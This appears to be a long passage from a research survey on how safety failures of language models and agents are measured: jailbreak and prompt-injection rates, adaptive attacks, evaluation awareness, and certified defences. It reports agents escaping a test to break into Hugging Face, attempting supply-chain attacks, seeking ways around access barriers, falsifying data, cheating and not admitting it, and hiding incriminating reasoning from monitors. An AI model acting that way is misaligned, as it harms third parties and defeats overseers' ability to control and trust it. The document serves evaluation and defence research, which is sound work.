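The same study also contains some of the better evidence that average safety and resistance to attack can improve together. Howe and colleagues tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without adding any safety training of their own. The smallest model refused 56% of the plain requests and the largest refused 98%. Larger models were also consistently harder to attack. This wasn't an automatic result of their higher refusal rates, because the researchers attacked only the requests that each model had refused. But this evidence comes from one model family, and the larger models differ from the smaller ones in much more than their refusal rates.

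Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, also reported gains on both measures. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a second program scores them, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer is equally safe or equally unsafe, none stands out and the model learns nothing about safety from that prompt. With eight independent answers, each safe with probability p, the chance of getting a mixture is

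1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

At p = 1%, only 7.7% of groups contain a mixture. The formula is symmetric, so the figure is the same when the model answers a prompt safely 99% of the time. If the chance of a violation is one in 10,000, only about 0.08% of groups include one. The method therefore provides little training signal on prompts that produce violations nearly always or very rarely.

Chen and colleagues address the first kind by also training the model to reproduce a safe example answer for each harmful prompt. They separately reward helpful answers to harmless prompts to keep the model from refusing too often. They call the complete method Beacon. In the table, the average safety error combines harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks with the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

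| Training method | Average safety error, Qwen3-8B | Harmful answers on HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | Average success of four attacks on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.5% | 27.7% | 11.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 4.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Beacon | 1.9% | 4.0% | 1.3% |

The three methods rank in the same order in every column, as one would expect if improving the average also improves resistance. Without any of this training, Qwen3-8B had an average safety error of 19.6%.

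But in the last two columns, all three methods have lower failure rates under attack than in the ordinary HarmBench test. Replacing Qwen3-8B's ordinary results with those of any of the other three models in the main comparison doesn't change this. Taken literally, the results imply that an attacker would have done better to make the harmful requests directly. The two tests may have used different requests or judges, or the attacks may have confused the models more than they persuaded them. In either case, 1.3% is weak evidence about what a competent attacker could achieve.

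SafeChain left Qwen3-8B with an average safety error of 29.4%, worse than with no extra training, yet it tied with Beacon for the lowest attack success rate under one of the four attacks. Chen and colleagues don't report how many attempts the attacks were allowed, and they don't test an attack designed specifically against Beacon.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open-weight models with 56 jailbreak techniques and several other attacks. Recent releases in the Qwen, GLM and Mistral families generally resisted attacks better than their predecessors, so resistance can improve as developers pay more attention to safety. But one prepared attack raised the failure rate of another recent model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, from 0.6% to 96.5%.

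The researchers also tried a prepared attack on commercial models, using the harmful requests in AdvBench.

| Model | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers, one prepared attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.77% | 83.85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.54% | 75.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.73% | 59.62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.73% | 1.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 3.46% |
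| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50% | 7.31% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the second-lowest failure rate without an attack and the highest with one. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.05, practically zero. The DeepSeek V3.2 results used here come from the chat interface that customers use. Through another interface, it gave harmful answers to 41% of requests without the attack and 93% with it. Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the attack relies on a feature of the programming interface that companies handle differently. Grok's service, for example, has an additional safety mechanism that blocks some requests. Some of the differences may therefore have little to do with how the companies trained their models.

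The results from Qwen2.5 and the commercial models are easier to reconcile given how much the plain rates vary in each group. The Qwen2.5 models refused between 56% and 98% of plain requests, while the models in the table differ by at most 12 of AdvBench's 520 requests. A high plain failure rate shows that a model is easy to misuse, so plain tests can identify the worst models. When several models all refuse about 98% of requests, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance, so they are little help in predicting which model would withstand an attack.

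Li and colleagues also found a case in which the two measures move in opposite directions. Some models can either reason at length before answering or answer at once. Without the researchers' extra attacks, four such models produced harmful text on 16.3% of requests from one benchmark when they reasoned and 9.3% when they didn't. But under the strongest attack, reasoning usually made models safer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave harmful responses to 0% of AdvBench requests with reasoning and 35.2% without it. Much of the harm in the first comparison was in the reasoning itself. When the models reasoned, their final answers were harmful 10.8% of the time, so the disadvantage would be much smaller if a developer hid the reasoning from users.

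### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Most of these attacks existed before the defenses that researchers tested them on. A fixed collection of attack prompts is in effect another input distribution, and its success rate is another average. A developer can lower that average by training the model to recognize those prompts, without making new attacks much harder to find.

Attacks differ in how much they adapt to their target. The prepared attack on commercial models was the same for every model. Meade and colleagues ran a new search against each model, which is a harder test because text that works on one model often fails on another. In their experiments, text found by searching on other models hardly ever worked on the preference-trained ones. A fully adaptive attacker also redesigns the method of attack after learning how the defense works.

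According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) examined 12 recent defenses whose designers had reported failure rates near zero. Attacks designed around each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time. The original tests had mainly shown that the defenses stopped attacks that weren't designed against them.

Like the earlier forecasts for attackers who don't adapt, a failure rate under fixed attacks is only a minimum. Ehghaghi and colleagues expect models to resist adaptive attacks less well than their figures show. The same caution applies to good results from adversarial training. A classifier trained on thousands of examples from one attack has had an unusually good chance to learn that attack's patterns, and the classifiers in the experiment by Howe and colleagues lost much of their advantage when the attack changed enough.

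Fixed attacks are still useful even though attackers can adapt. They are easy to run and repeat, and a high success rate is a problem no matter how the attacker achieved it. They also allow a fair comparison between two versions of a model if the developer hasn't trained either version on them. But a developer who wants to claim that a model resists attacks needs testers who know how the defense works and have time to change their approach.

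### Rarer violations that remain severe

The most serious failures can also remain when the violation rate falls. A 2026 audit tested Claude models against Anthropic's constitution, a document of about 30,000 words that sets out how the models should behave. The testers divided the constitution into 205 rules. A language model acting as auditor then held long conversations with each model to try to make it break the rules, and the testers rated the severity of each confirmed violation.

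| Model | Confirmed violations | Violation rate | Highest severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 of 200 | 15.0% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 of 205 | 7.3% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 204 | 4.4% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 238 | 2.9% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 205 | 2.0% | 6 |

The auditor chose its inputs to elicit violations, so the falling rates are evidence that newer models violate less often under at least this kind of pressure. But the highest severity stayed at 9 from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, even though the rate fell by more than half.

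Sonnet 4.6 looks like an exception, but its lower maximum could easily be luck. When a model has few violations, testers have few chances to see a severe one. If one violation in five were rated 9 or 10, the chance of finding none that severe would be 41% among four violations and about 0.1% among 30. These maxima are also only the worst results in about 200 conversations. When the testers tried a different search method, they found violations that the auditor had missed.

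A model that refuses every malicious request in a test can still comply with a persistent user. Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in Anthropic's own tests, but in a longer conversation during the audit, it wrote about 600 lines of working code for attacking industrial control systems.

### Unfamiliar situations without an attacker

A model can also fail because the situation has changed, even if nobody is trying to make it fail. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) tested this with 351 scenarios in which a model picks one of several actions. Each scenario had a second version with a short update that made the usual safe choice harmful. For example, an assistant should normally leave files and running programs alone, but if a program is encrypting a company's file server, waiting does more damage than stopping it.

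Their main measure is the brittleness rate: of the scenarios where a model first picks the right action, the share in which it sticks to that action after the update has made it wrong. The rate averaged 32.4% across 12 models, compared with 15.1% on everyday reasoning questions altered in a similar way. Every model was more brittle on the safety scenarios, so a general difficulty with changed stories doesn't fully explain the problem.

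Accuracy before the update poorly predicted what happened afterwards. In scenarios about sharing limited resources, all 12 models chose correctly more than 90% of the time before the update.

| Model | Correct before the update | Brittleness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 51.6% |
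| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 90.0% |

Three of these models had the same accuracy, yet among them GPT-5.4 was almost twice as brittle as Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest accuracy of all 12 models and the second-highest brittleness rate. In this category, the more accurate models tended to be more brittle, with a correlation of about 0.6 between accuracy and brittleness across the 12. With so few models, the correlation could be due to chance, and it falls to about 0.5 without Llama-3.1-8B, which Choi and Kwon treat separately because it often seemed unable to follow the scenario.

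The other models usually recognized what had changed. The researchers examined 121 written explanations of wrong choices from 11 models. Apart from Llama-3.1-8B, every model acknowledged the update in every explanation but kept to its original choice. In about three-quarters of all the explanations, the model wrote that it would refuse that kind of action whatever the circumstances. Training seems to have taught these models a rule that works in most situations but not when to make an exception.

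Sometimes a model rejected the update as a possible trick. That is a mistake in this test, where every update is true, but it could be good judgment when an attacker tells a false story. A model that accepted every update would get a perfect score here but be easy to deceive. To distinguish good judgment from gullibility, a test would also need false updates that a careful model should doubt.

Choi and Kwon also wrote 24 scenarios in which an agent's usual safe action would lead to a catastrophe. Standard safeguards, which check whether an action looks harmful in itself, caught none of them because each action would normally have been safe. A checker that also considered the current situation caught all 24 and raised no false alarms when the agent acted correctly. Because the test was small, such a checker could still miss up to about 12% of similar cases, which makes its success less informative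 than the standard safeguards' failure.

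## Failure rates and incidents in released models and agents

System cards for commercial models often cover both plain harmful requests and attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gave harmless answers to 99.78% of plain harmful requests in six languages, a violation rate of about one in 450. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that attacks on the same model in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

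VentureBeat seems to have mislabeled the attack figures. Anthropic's coding test gives much lower results, and gives them for one attempt and for 200. They are 0.3% and 10.0% when the model reasons at length before acting, and 0.7% and 17.5% when it doesn't. Results for one, ten and 100 attempts are reported in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which covers agents that use many kinds of software tools. VentureBeat's article also gives the model's score on that benchmark as 4.7%.

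### What the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 count

The coding test and part of the benchmark concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that an agent reads while working for someone else. The user asks for nothing harmful, and the violation is often an action, such as an unauthorized payment, so the attack tests mostly don't measure willingness to answer harmful questions. Gray Swan also selected attacks that had already worked on several models. The difference between 0.22% and 63% therefore doesn't show how much more often attacks succeed than plain requests.

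Results for different numbers of attempts are easier to compare because they come from one test of one model. If every attempt in the benchmark had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 63%. In the coding test, an independent 0.3% chance per attempt would give 45% after 200 attempts, but the actual figure was 10%. The likely reason is that a few scenarios were easy to attack and most were very hard.

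The violation rate on plain requests also depends heavily on what the model is doing. Anthropic gave 49 malicious requests, ten times each, to models working in Claude Code, its coding agent, without trying to trick the models.

| Share of requests or attacks that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests in chat | 1.13% | 0.22% |
| Malicious requests in Claude Code | 36.94% | 22.20% |
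| The same, with Anthropic's standard safety instructions | 4.90% | 2.65% |
| Prompt injection in coding, one attempt | 17.7% | 0.3% |
| Prompt injection in coding, 200 attempts | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Without the safety instructions, Opus 4.5 failed to refuse malicious coding requests about 100 times as often as it gave harmful answers in chat. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, since a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful.

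Opus 4.5 did best in a test of agents that operate a computer. An adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario never succeeded when the model reasoned at length, but succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios when it did not. The test probably had only 14 scenarios, since the attack success rates that Anthropic reports for 200 attempts, such as 14.3%, 28.6% and 92.9%, are all multiples of one fourteenth. If so, the exact version of the rule of three implies that the attacker could still succeed in up to 19% of similar scenarios when the model reasons at length.

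### Whether the gap has narrowed

Opus 4.5 improved on Sonnet 4.5 in every row of the table, but by very different factors. The success rate of a single injection attempt fell about 60-fold, while that of 200 attempts fell sevenfold. The gap between the two rates shrank from 52 percentage points to 10, but making 200 attempts instead of one now multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 33, up from four. The smaller gap is reassuring for a company concerned with the total number of successful attacks, but the larger ratio is a reason not to judge a model by single attempts.

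OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows a similar pattern. In OpenAI's automated prompt injection tests, the failure rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. On a separate set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a threefold improvement. Because the two tests use different attacks, comparing these improvements is less reliable than the comparison between the Claude models.

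The improvement did not continue with the next release, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026). In passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI reports that jailbreak resistance had regressed and that it adjusted when both new models refuse high-risk requests. Thezvi writes that this only partly solved the problem.

No single measure of the gap covers all these models. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models scored close to perfect on its single-request tests and that it planned harder ones. The later figure of 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 comes from a different set of requests, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models became less safe. Results from OpenAI's deliberately difficult conversations can't be compared with those from either set. The available comparisons suggest that developers have made persistent attacks harder since 2025, though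 not steadily, and that repeated attempts still succeed far more often than single ones.

### An incident and the test that followed it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult hacking problems escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, investigated the attack and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers. No outside attacker had chosen the agents' inputs.

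OpenAI later built a test that recreated the same temptation. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text called a flag. It then planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

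Sol's result makes the behavior in July look less rare. An agent that attacks outside systems in a tiny fraction of its work may do so more than half the time when it faces an almost impossible problem and a shortcut it is forbidden to take. OpenAI didn't have this test before the incident.

Astra also did better than Sol in OpenAI's other tests of whether agents respect limits, though it didn't always get a perfect score.

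| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a safety program's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work, default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

In the third row, Astra looked for a way around the restriction in nearly one in five runs, although most of those situations were low-stakes. The first two rows alone could suggest that it always respects restrictions. On September 9, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of what such results can establish. It cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and notes that the test with the planted flag covers only two planted services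 during unusually hard problems.

### What OpenAI's 54,000 cases are

The last row of the table comes from 54,218 tasks that people at OpenAI had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last turn and had each model produce a new final turn. Another language model simulated the replies from software tools. A monitoring program then graded the model's actions on a scale from 0 to 4. Each case is therefore one new final turn in an old coding task, not an attack or a complete project.

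Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one example, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages, without asking the user. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a rate of such actions of up to one in 18,000 for tasks like these, assuming that the monitor would recognize such a plan.

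That assumption is less secure for Astra than for Sol. The monitor judged behavior by reading each model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious violations but only half of Astra's, the true totals would be 73 and 68, and most of the improvement would disappear. OpenAI doesn't report that this happened, but the flags alone can't rule it out.

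### The same model in a different simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tested Astra before its release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a difficult hacking exercise after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. The researchers ran each scenario five times and looked for supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people rely on. Other language models simulated every system, so no real project was at risk.

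Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs (about 145 of 500), and Sol did in 6%. GPT-5.5 never did, but the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives Astra's rate as 29.2% and describes these as completed attacks. But the Institute counted attempted deliveries, and some of the simulated project maintainers blocked the code.

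OpenAI's system card contains a lower figure from an earlier round of the same evaluation, in which Astra showed the behavior in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Souly and colleagues made the simulation more realistic between the two rounds and may have counted the behavior differently. Either change could have affected the rate, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

The wording of the instructions mattered even more. The standard version listed the networks the agent could attack, and the internet wasn't among them. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of bounds, attacks on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. These runs used the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early tests, so the rates are higher than they would be across all 100 scenarios.

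In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs it treated the reply as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic.

### How both results can be true

The forbidden target in OpenAI's test was inside the test equipment, while the targets in the Institute's scenarios were outside projects on a simulated internet. A rate of zero in OpenAI's test therefore puts no upper limit on the rate in the Institute's scenarios. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on the trap in its test, but it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. That training could easily have carried over better to one situation than to the other.

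The simulation of coding work is also compatible with the Institute's result. Suppose that one in 100,000 coding tasks puts an agent in a situation like the Institute's scenarios, and that Astra then attacks 29% of the time. Among 54,218 tasks, the expected number of attacks would be 0.16, and the chance of seeing none would be about 85%, so the average over past coding tasks would look almost the same with or without this danger. But if the model handled a million tasks a day, it would attempt about three attacks daily.

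Ability may explain part of the difference between Astra and Sol in the Institute's test. An attack takes several steps, and some runs ended because the model couldn't complete one of them within its budget. A more capable model can get further even if it is no more likely to try to break the rules. OpenAI may therefore be right that Astra stays within limits more often than Sol in most situations, even though Astra causes more severe violations in this one.

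The Institute switched off the programs that OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking, and OpenAI also ran its planted-flag test without such safeguards, so neither result describes the product exactly as customers use it. Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would probably have stopped much of the behavior. Testing without safeguards makes the model's own tendencies easier to measure, but estimating the risk to the public also requires knowing how often the safeguards fail in the same situations.

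### Why incidents don't give a rate

The break-in at Hugging Face proves that agents can attack an outside company without anyone asking them to. It doesn't show how often they do, because nobody knows how many comparable opportunities agents have had. One such attack in 1,000 opportunities would call for very different precautions from one in a billion.

Some incidents are also more likely to be found than others. An attack that disrupts a well-known company attracts attention, while an agent that reads a file it shouldn't may leave no visible damage. Detection also depends on how much a company checks. Suppose two companies each run a million agent tasks, and one task in 10,000 breaks a rule. If the first company checks every task and the second checks 1% of them, the first will find about 100 violations and the second about one. Counting disclosed incidents would make the more careful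 company look 100 times worse.

AISI does know the number of runs for an incident of its own. In July 2026, it gave agents live internet access during a hacking exercise, and it later found 19 actions beyond the permitted limits in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and two came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate is a poor estimate of how often agents exceed their limits in general, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet.

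Systematic testing suggests that the milder forms of this behavior are common. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to achieve its goal. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives Sol's rate in AISI's hacking tests as 12.6%. Most of these attempts never became public incidents because they happened inside tests.

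Incidents are most useful for deciding what to test next. OpenAI's planted flag and the Institute's 100 scenarios both started from real cases. According to Help Net Security, AISI acknowledges that this approach is limited, because testers also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and nobody yet has a good method for that.

### When a model recognizes a test

All of these rates could be wrong if models behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior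 under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

A simple calculation shows when recognition matters. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, a its violation rate in those runs, and u its rate in the others. Then

reported rate = w · a + (1 − w) · u.

If the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, its violation rate on recognized tests, a, is zero. Its violation rate when it does not recognize a test, u, is then the reported rate divided by 1 − w, where w is the share of tests it recognizes. For a reported rate of 0.17%, u is 0.34% if the model recognizes half of the tests and 17% if it recognizes 99% of them. If it recognizes every test, the reported rate gives no information about u.

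Testers don't know w, the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, because they can count only the runs where it writes down its suspicion. The model might also miss the signs of a test during routine work but notice them when an opportunity to misbehave looks too good to be true. The unrecognized runs would then be mostly ones in which it had little reason to misbehave, and dividing by 1 − w would give too low an estimate.

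Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Souly and colleagues believe that Astra may have carried out some of its attacks because it had worked out that the targets were simulated, so attacking them would hurt nobody. They still find the behavior concerning. A model can wrongly decide that a real system is a simulation, and AISI reports that in real incidents, models from other companies have made this mistake and then taken forbidden actions.

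OpenAI's simulation of past coding work uses real conversations, which reduces the problem of models recognizing tests but doesn't eliminate it. Astra showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of the simulated endings, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every task where either model had voiced such a suspicion. Voiced suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the comparison can't rule out an effect from suspicions the models didn't write down.

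Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects it is being tested, even if it doesn't say so in writing. In its tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognizing an evaluation. From this and other examinations of the model's internals, Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests wasn't hiding bad behavior to a significant degree. The method depends on finding the right internal activity, and the conclusion applies only to Opus 4.5.

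Test awareness is less of a problem for single harmful requests, because a test can use the exact words a real user would send. A test of an agent needs a convincing world of files, websites and people, and a more capable model has more ways to notice mistakes in it. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and is better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The two models had similar results on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but those results are weaker evidence about the newer model.

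## How far worst-case guarantees for language models reach

A measured violation rate can be misleading if the model recognized the test. A proof about every input in a stated set avoids this problem because it also covers inputs nobody has tried. Undetectable backdoors show that developers can't derive such a proof from a low average alone. Adversarial training makes attacks harder but doesn't prove a limit on their success. Most of the guarantees researchers have proved so far either require adding something to the model or cover a narrow set of inputs.

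### What a guarantee has to specify

Suppose a developer claims that no prompt of up to 50 tokens can make a model reveal a certain password. The inputs are all texts of up to 50 tokens, the property is that the answer doesn't reveal the password, and the judge is a program that searches the answer for the password. The guarantee doesn't cover a prompt of 51 tokens, or an answer that spells the password backwards, which the program would miss. The developer must also state whether the guarantee is certain or relies partly on sampling and so holds with, say, 99.9% confidence.

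Calculating the exact worst case of a neural network is infeasible for most practical problems, so researchers look for bounds on it instead. Schwinn and colleagues explain that a successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm, and a certificate gives an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that covers a particular input and a set of changes to it. The two bounds are usually far apart, and the gap is larger for language models because of their size and the number of possible texts.

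### Erasing what an attacker added

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, protect a model with a filter, a second program that labels each prompt harmful or harmless. Their method, erase-and-check, deals with attackers who disguise a harmful request by adding tokens to it. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, the method works like this:

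1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The software erases the last token, and the filter checks what is left.
3. The software repeats this until it has erased 20 tokens.
4. If the filter flags any of the 21 versions, the system rejects the prompt.

One of the 21 versions is the original request without the added tokens. If the filter flags that request, no ending of up to 20 tokens can get it past the filter. So 21 checks cover all such endings, which are far too many to try one by one.

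Here an average does lead to a worst-case guarantee, because the method reduces every attack in the set to the plain request. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the system flagged 92% of AdvBench's 520 requests in their plain form, so it will flag at least 92% of them on average whatever ending an attacker adds. A smaller classifier trained for the task flagged all 120 held-out requests.

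For the other 8% of requests, an attacker may not need to add anything. The guarantee also doesn't cover rewording, since a reworded request is a new request that the filter might not flag.

The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 100-token prompt with up to six added tokens, the numbers of versions to check are:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
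| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 586 |
| Scattered anywhere | 1.27 billion |

With the small classifier, checking for up to 20 tokens in one block took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds, even though the test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens.

Each check also gives the filter another chance to reject a harmless prompt. "How do I shoot my boss for the company website?" is a question about photography, but without its last four words it looks like a threat. When the system erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the small classifier. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, which covered subjects like solar energy and Marie Curie. The system would probably reject harmless questions about dangerous subjects more often.

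### Voting over altered copies

Guarantees from randomized smoothing can also cover changes to the request itself. The method, developed for images, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A small change to the picture barely alters the mixture of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. For text, the method hides or replaces random tokens instead of adding noise.

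Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens. Suppose a request has N tokens, each copy shows the filter a random k of them, and an attacker replaces r tokens. The chance that a copy shows none of the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of N. The filter's answers on those copies can't change, because the filter sees exactly what it saw before. At worst, the attacker changes its answers on all the others, so the share of copies it flags falls by at most 1 − ρ.

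For example, suppose a request has 20 tokens, each copy shows five of them, and the filter flags 95% of the copies before the attack.

| Tokens replaced | Copies showing a replaced token | Lowest possible share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 70% |
| 2 | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 34.9% |

The majority vote is guaranteed to stay the same if two tokens are replaced, but not if three are. In practice, developers estimate the 95% figure from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only at a stated confidence level.

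Few filters could recognize a harmful request from a quarter of its tokens. Showing more of the request makes the filter more accurate but weakens the guarantee. If each copy shows 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough to reverse the vote. Yet Cheng and colleagues report certificates for an average of about 14.6 replaced tokens at that setting. Their theorem, as printed, requires a smaller margin of votes than the one derived in its proof, so the reported certificates don't follow from the proof.

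The smoothed model also became less useful when it was given fewer tokens. Its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 68.3% with 90% of the tokens to 34.2% with 10%. Another table in the paper gives much higher scores on the same exam, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, obtained more modest certificates. They used GPT-4o as a filter, replaced random tokens in each copy of the prompt, and certified robustness on AdvBench to an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. When the attacker could change only an ending, the average was 6.41 tokens with a filter based on Llama-3-8B.

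They also tried a strong attack that could add 20 tokens. It defeated nearly every defense that didn't use randomness, but models with randomized defenses still refused 62% to 88% of the harmful requests. The researchers don't take this as evidence of safety, because random changes can stop an attack program from finding successful inputs even when they exist. They expect the true resistance of randomized filters to be low, since 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. The certificates cover only a few tokens, so how these defenses perform against attacks between that length and 20 tokens remains largely unknown.

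Some published certificates also depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM, an early defense of this kind, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. If each copy independently resists the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies resist is

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

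With 11 copies and an 80% chance that the changes to any one copy stop the attack (α), the defense works 98.8% of the time. If an attacker finds wording that survives the changes more often, so that α is 40%, the defense works only 25% of the time. The formal certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates α by assuming that the attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, because the success rates of real attacks decline gradually. The paper proposes a certificate that allows for a small chance that the attack succeeds, but the result still depends on how fragile the attack is.

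Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it also works with closed models. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a version for any language model and reports that it withstands adaptive attacks. The result on adaptive attacks comes from testing, so it doesn't extend the guarantee to untested attacks.

### Proven bounds for a single prompt

A guarantee can also cover a single prompt and all the answers a model might give. These answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use a program to search this tree for harmful answers. They assume that harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it, so once a branch becomes harmful, the program adds that branch's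 whole probability to a running total and stops exploring it.

This total is a proven lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer, because unexplored branches can only add to the total. The program decides where to look using patterns in the model's internal activity that tend to accompany harmful answers. If those patterns are a poor guide, the program finds less harm and the bound is weaker but still correct. Importance sampling can estimate the same probability more closely, but it doesn't prove a bound.

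The researchers tested three small open-weight models with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, but the search proved lower bounds of up to about 1.3 in a million. In a few settings the search found none either, and the bound was zero.

A lower bound on the probability of a violation can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a developer tolerates a probability of one in a billion, a proven lower bound of one in a million shows that the prompt exceeds that limit. A lower bound of zero is compatible with a true probability of zero or of 20%.

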